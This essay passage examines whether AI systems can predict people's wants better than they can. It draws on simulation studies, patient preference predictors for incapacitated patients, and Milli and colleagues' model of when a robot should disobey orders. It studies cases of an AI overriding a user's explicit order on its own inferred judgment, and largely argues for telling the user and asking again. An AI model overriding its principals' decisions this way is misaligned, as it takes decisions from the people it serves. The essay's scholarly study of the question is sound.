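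Several things could explain why Park and colleagues did better. They used a different model and had interviews as well as survey answers, and most of their questions were about settled opinions on politics, religion and family. Peng and colleagues often asked about situations that were new to participants. Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's checks, comparing how often a simulation agrees with the person and with a generic simulation that has no information about her. A simulation given only demographic details agreed more with the generic one. A simulation given the fullest data matched the person 73 per cent of the time and the generic simulation 64 per cent, so it captured something specific to her.

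*Large Language Models as Digital Twins (2026)* also warns that averages can mislead. The study had language models fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would, using text those people had written. The average error was often low, but in many cases only because the models' answers stayed close to what they would have predicted for anybody. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

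Choices that involve money were harder to predict. Park's participants also played five economic games for real stakes, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fullest simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for each game gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own repeat choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. So hours of people talking about themselves did not help a model predict what they would do with their money. One reason is that the simulations tended to maximize earnings more than the people did.

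### What a match with someone's own answers can show

All these studies scored the system against what the person said or chose. This is sensible if the aim is to replace her in a survey, but it can't show that a system knows her wants better than she does, because it treats her own answer as correct by definition. If a researcher showed the man from the nursery a row of photographs and asked him to pick the tree he wanted, he would mistakenly pick the beech. A perfect simulation of him would make the same mistake and be scored as correct.

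A simulation can also match a person's words without matching their contents. If the survey asked the American to name her favourite salad leaf and she wrote "endive", a simulation that wrote "endive" would score a match whichever plant she had in mind. The tests therefore do not show whether the system grasps what her word names.

A fairer test would ask both people and a system to predict the people's later choices, then compare the predictions with what the people chose. Park and colleagues' retest comes close to this. A person's first answer can serve as a prediction of her answer two weeks later, and it was right 79.5 per cent of the time. No simulation matched people's first answers that often. On this evidence, people predict themselves better than the system does, at least over two weeks and on questions they have already answered once.

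A system might one day beat that score, and it could then be partly right to say that it knew her better than she knew herself. People's answers vary from day to day for trivial reasons, so an estimate that combined many answers might be closer to her stable opinion than any one of them. But she might have changed her mind between the two surveys, and a system that kept giving her old answer would then be less accurate about what she wants now.

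It also matters how the system got its answer. Park and colleagues found that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. A model that finds an answer in a transcript knows what the participant wants because she told the interviewer. Inferring an answer is more impressive, but the participant could easily have made some of these inferences herself, such as that she probably has no supervisor at work because she is a full-time student.

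### Predicting what patients would want

Doctors have a practical reason to want such predictions. When a patient can't decide for herself, her relatives usually have to choose the treatment she would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies that tested how accurately relatives predict these choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their relatives independently guessed what they had said. The review covered 2,595 patient-relative pairs and 19,526 paired answers.

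Relatives often guess wrong about what treatment a patient would want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2006 review for the claim that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68 per cent. That seems a little low, since *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median of 71 per cent, with a range from 33 to 100. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes relatives as no more reliable than chance. They clearly do better than a coin toss, but that may be the wrong comparison. If 70 per cent of patients refuse a ventilator, anyone who always guesses "refuse" will be right 70 per cent of the time without having met any of them.

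In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using this kind of regularity in a patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, it would use a survey of many people's characteristics and treatment preferences to estimate what a particular patient would want, based on what similar people said. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that would train a language model on the patient's own messages, records and other writing. Nobody has yet shown whether an AI system would predict patients' choices better or worse than their relatives do, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

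Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalized version faces a dilemma. If a patient's messages contain evidence of what she would want, her family and doctors can read it themselves, with more of its context than the model would preserve. If the messages contain no such evidence, the model can only produce a plausible answer based on what people in general want.

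Park and colleagues' finding about their interviews suggests a case between the two. The evidence may be scattered across messages, none of which states the answer alone, and a model might be good at putting it together. It is unknown whether this happens with decisions about ventilators, which most people seldom discuss. Even if it does, relatives could ask the system to show them the messages instead of just its conclusion.

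Externalism makes clearer one advantage that a person's messages have over a prediction of what she wants. Suppose a patient once wrote to her sister that she would never want "life support". She might have meant only a ventilator, or whatever doctors count as life support, which could include a feeding tube. A prediction that she would refuse the tube hides this ambiguity, but her sister can at least read the message and consider what the patient meant.

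Treatment records can also mislead a model about what a patient wants. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of a history of mistrust. A model could take a missing order as a sign that a patient wants resuscitation, when she declined the form only because she distrusted the hospital.

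Patients' own answers are an imperfect standard here too, because patients gave them while they were well, about imaginary situations, and can't be asked again in a coma. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. A system that perfectly predicted a patient's questionnaire answers might still be wrong about what she would want when the prediction was used.

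### Telling her and asking again

Unlike a patient in a coma, most users can answer questions. Suppose the man tells his assistant that he wants an elm like the one his grandfather planted. A week later he sends it a photograph of a beech from a nursery's website and says, "Order that one." The assistant could order the beech, or it could order an elm, having inferred that he wants one. It could also tell him the tree is a beech and ask which tree he wants.

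If he replies that he meant an elm, the assistant has learned that its inference was right, and he has made the decision. If he says he likes the beech anyway, he may have formed a new want or cared less about elms than it seemed, but the difference doesn't affect which tree to order.

When the disagreement is about a word, the missing fact is about the person's own history. The assistant can tell the American that people in Ohio and London use "endive" for different plants, show her pictures of both, and ask which she would like tonight. She can choose from the pictures even though she may not be able to say which plant she had in mind when she first asked, like the traveller who learns that he has been switched but not when.

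When a system's only advantage over a person is that it predicts well, it can tell her what its prediction is based on. If a woman wants to pay for a year of Italian lessons, her AI assistant might mention that she dropped out of her last three courses. She may know something the records don't contain, such as that she was looking after her father at the time. If so, a system that declined to book the lessons without telling her would have missed the best evidence available.

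A little arithmetic shows when it is worth asking. Suppose the assistant is right about what the man wants with probability *p*. After hearing the missing fact, he still asks for the wrong tree with probability *e*. Count getting the right tree as 1 and the wrong tree as 0, and let *c* be the cost of bothering him. If the assistant acts on its inference, the expected value is *p*. If it tells him and asks again, the expected value is 1 − *e* − *c*. So asking is better when

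*e* + *c* < 1 − *p*.

If *p* is 0.9, *e* is 0.03 and *c* is 0.02, asking is worth 0.95 and acting without asking is worth 0.9. If *p* were 0.99, acting without asking would be better, which is why people don't mind when a phone corrects an obvious spelling mistake. But the assistant has only its own estimate of *p*. If it estimates 0.99 but is right only 85 per cent of the time, it will act without asking when it should have asked. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although the effects of some, such as planting the wrong tree, may last a century.

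The choice-blindness experiments suggest that telling people things can influence them. If an assistant began with "You really want the elm", some users would probably agree whether or not it was true. It would be safer for the assistant to say what the tree is and let the man answer before offering any opinion about what he wants.

### The formal case for disobedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a simpler choice, in which a robot can either follow a person's order or do something else. Their model works like this:

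1. Each action has certain features, such as the height and price of a tree. The person gives each feature a weight, and an action's value to her is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. In symbols, R(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a), where θ is the list of weights and φ(s, a) is the list of features that action *a* has in situation *s*.
2. She knows the weights, and the robot doesn't.
3. She chooses her orders as annotators choose answers under Boltzmann rationality, except that the probability is proportional to exp(R/β), so a larger β here means *more* mistakes.
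4. The robot estimates the weights from her orders so far and takes the action that is best according to its estimate.

The autonomy advantage, written Δ, is how much more value the robot's actions produce on average than following a person's orders would. If the robot's model of her is correct and it makes the best use of her orders, Δ is never negative, because the robot can always obey and departs from an order only when it expects to do better. It will always obey only if she never makes mistakes, and it must sometimes disobey to gain any advantage.

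The more mistakes a person makes in her orders to a robot, the more the robot can eventually gain by correcting them. But her mistakes also make her orders worse evidence of what she wants, so the robot takes longer to learn what that is.

Whether a robot does better than it would by always obeying depends on whether its model is correct. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten features and ten possible actions. Robots given too few features disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots given extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than if they had always obeyed.

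The nursery example shows how this could happen. Suppose the robot considers only height and price, and the elm is exactly halfway between two other trees on both. No set of weights makes the elm the single best choice, because one of the other trees will always be at least as good. The man could order the elm every spring and the robot would still treat his order as a mistake, because it has no feature for being the kind of tree his grandfather planted.

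Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect such gaps. The robot obeys the first few orders (ten in their simulations) and checks after each one whether its own method would have led it to the same action if that order had been the first it received. With a method that picks the weights that make the order most probable, the two actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot probably lacks some feature that the person cares about, and it should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience for now.

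The model fits the elm case imperfectly. Like the usual model of annotators, it allows only for random mistakes, but the man reliably points at beeches because he thinks they are elms. A robot that learned only from where he pointed would become confident that he wanted beeches. If the robot's feature for endive tracks the American plant, the robot will also treat a Londoner's correct order as a mistake. The model compares only obeying and overriding, and leaves out telling the man "That's a beech", which is usually better than either.

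### The autonomy objection

Many people would object to an assistant that overrode its user, even if it were always right about what she wanted. In their view, the user is entitled to decide which of her wants to act on, not just to get a good result. A system that acts on an inferred want takes that decision from her even when the inference is correct.

One reply is that following an order doesn't always respect the decision behind it. The man decided on an elm, and he pointed at the beech only because he thought it was an elm. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *On Liberty* about a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But Mill added that if the danger is uncertain, others should only warn him.

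The reply works well when the person is mistaken about the thing itself, because the system is then carrying out what the person has already decided. It works less well when a word has two contents. The American's history may show which plant she used to mean, but she might prefer to decide afresh. The reply hardly works at all for predictions. A man may know that his wife always orders the fish, and may be right about tonight, but his prediction doesn't make the choice for her.

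A person's later endorsement of the system's choice could be a poor test of whether the system knew what she wanted, because the choice may have produced the endorsement, just as going to classes can make someone want to learn Italian.

Mill allowed force only where there was no time for a warning. This also limits the reply, because an assistant that orders trees or salads nearly always has time to give one. The case for an assistant acting on an inferred want is therefore strongest in hospitals, where a patient may be unable to hear the missing fact or answer a question.

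Even there, knowing what she would choose doesn't by itself settle what others should do. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates what a patient would have decided from the ethical claim that her relatives ought to follow it. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* says that people often defend that claim as a way of respecting her former autonomy. Not every relative accepts it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions supported using predictors, while the other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to what was best for the patient. A major theme of the interviews was that relatives, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how to decide.

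That would be a surprising use of the autonomy objection, since it would appeal to the relatives' autonomy. A more accurate predictor wouldn't address their objection. But relatives who do want to follow the patient's wishes could help make predictions unnecessary. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* summarizes a study in which relatives who had heard the patient discuss her values with a member of the research team guessed her preferences more accurately than those who hadn't. Relatives could have that conversation with her while she is still well, and ask what she means by "life support".
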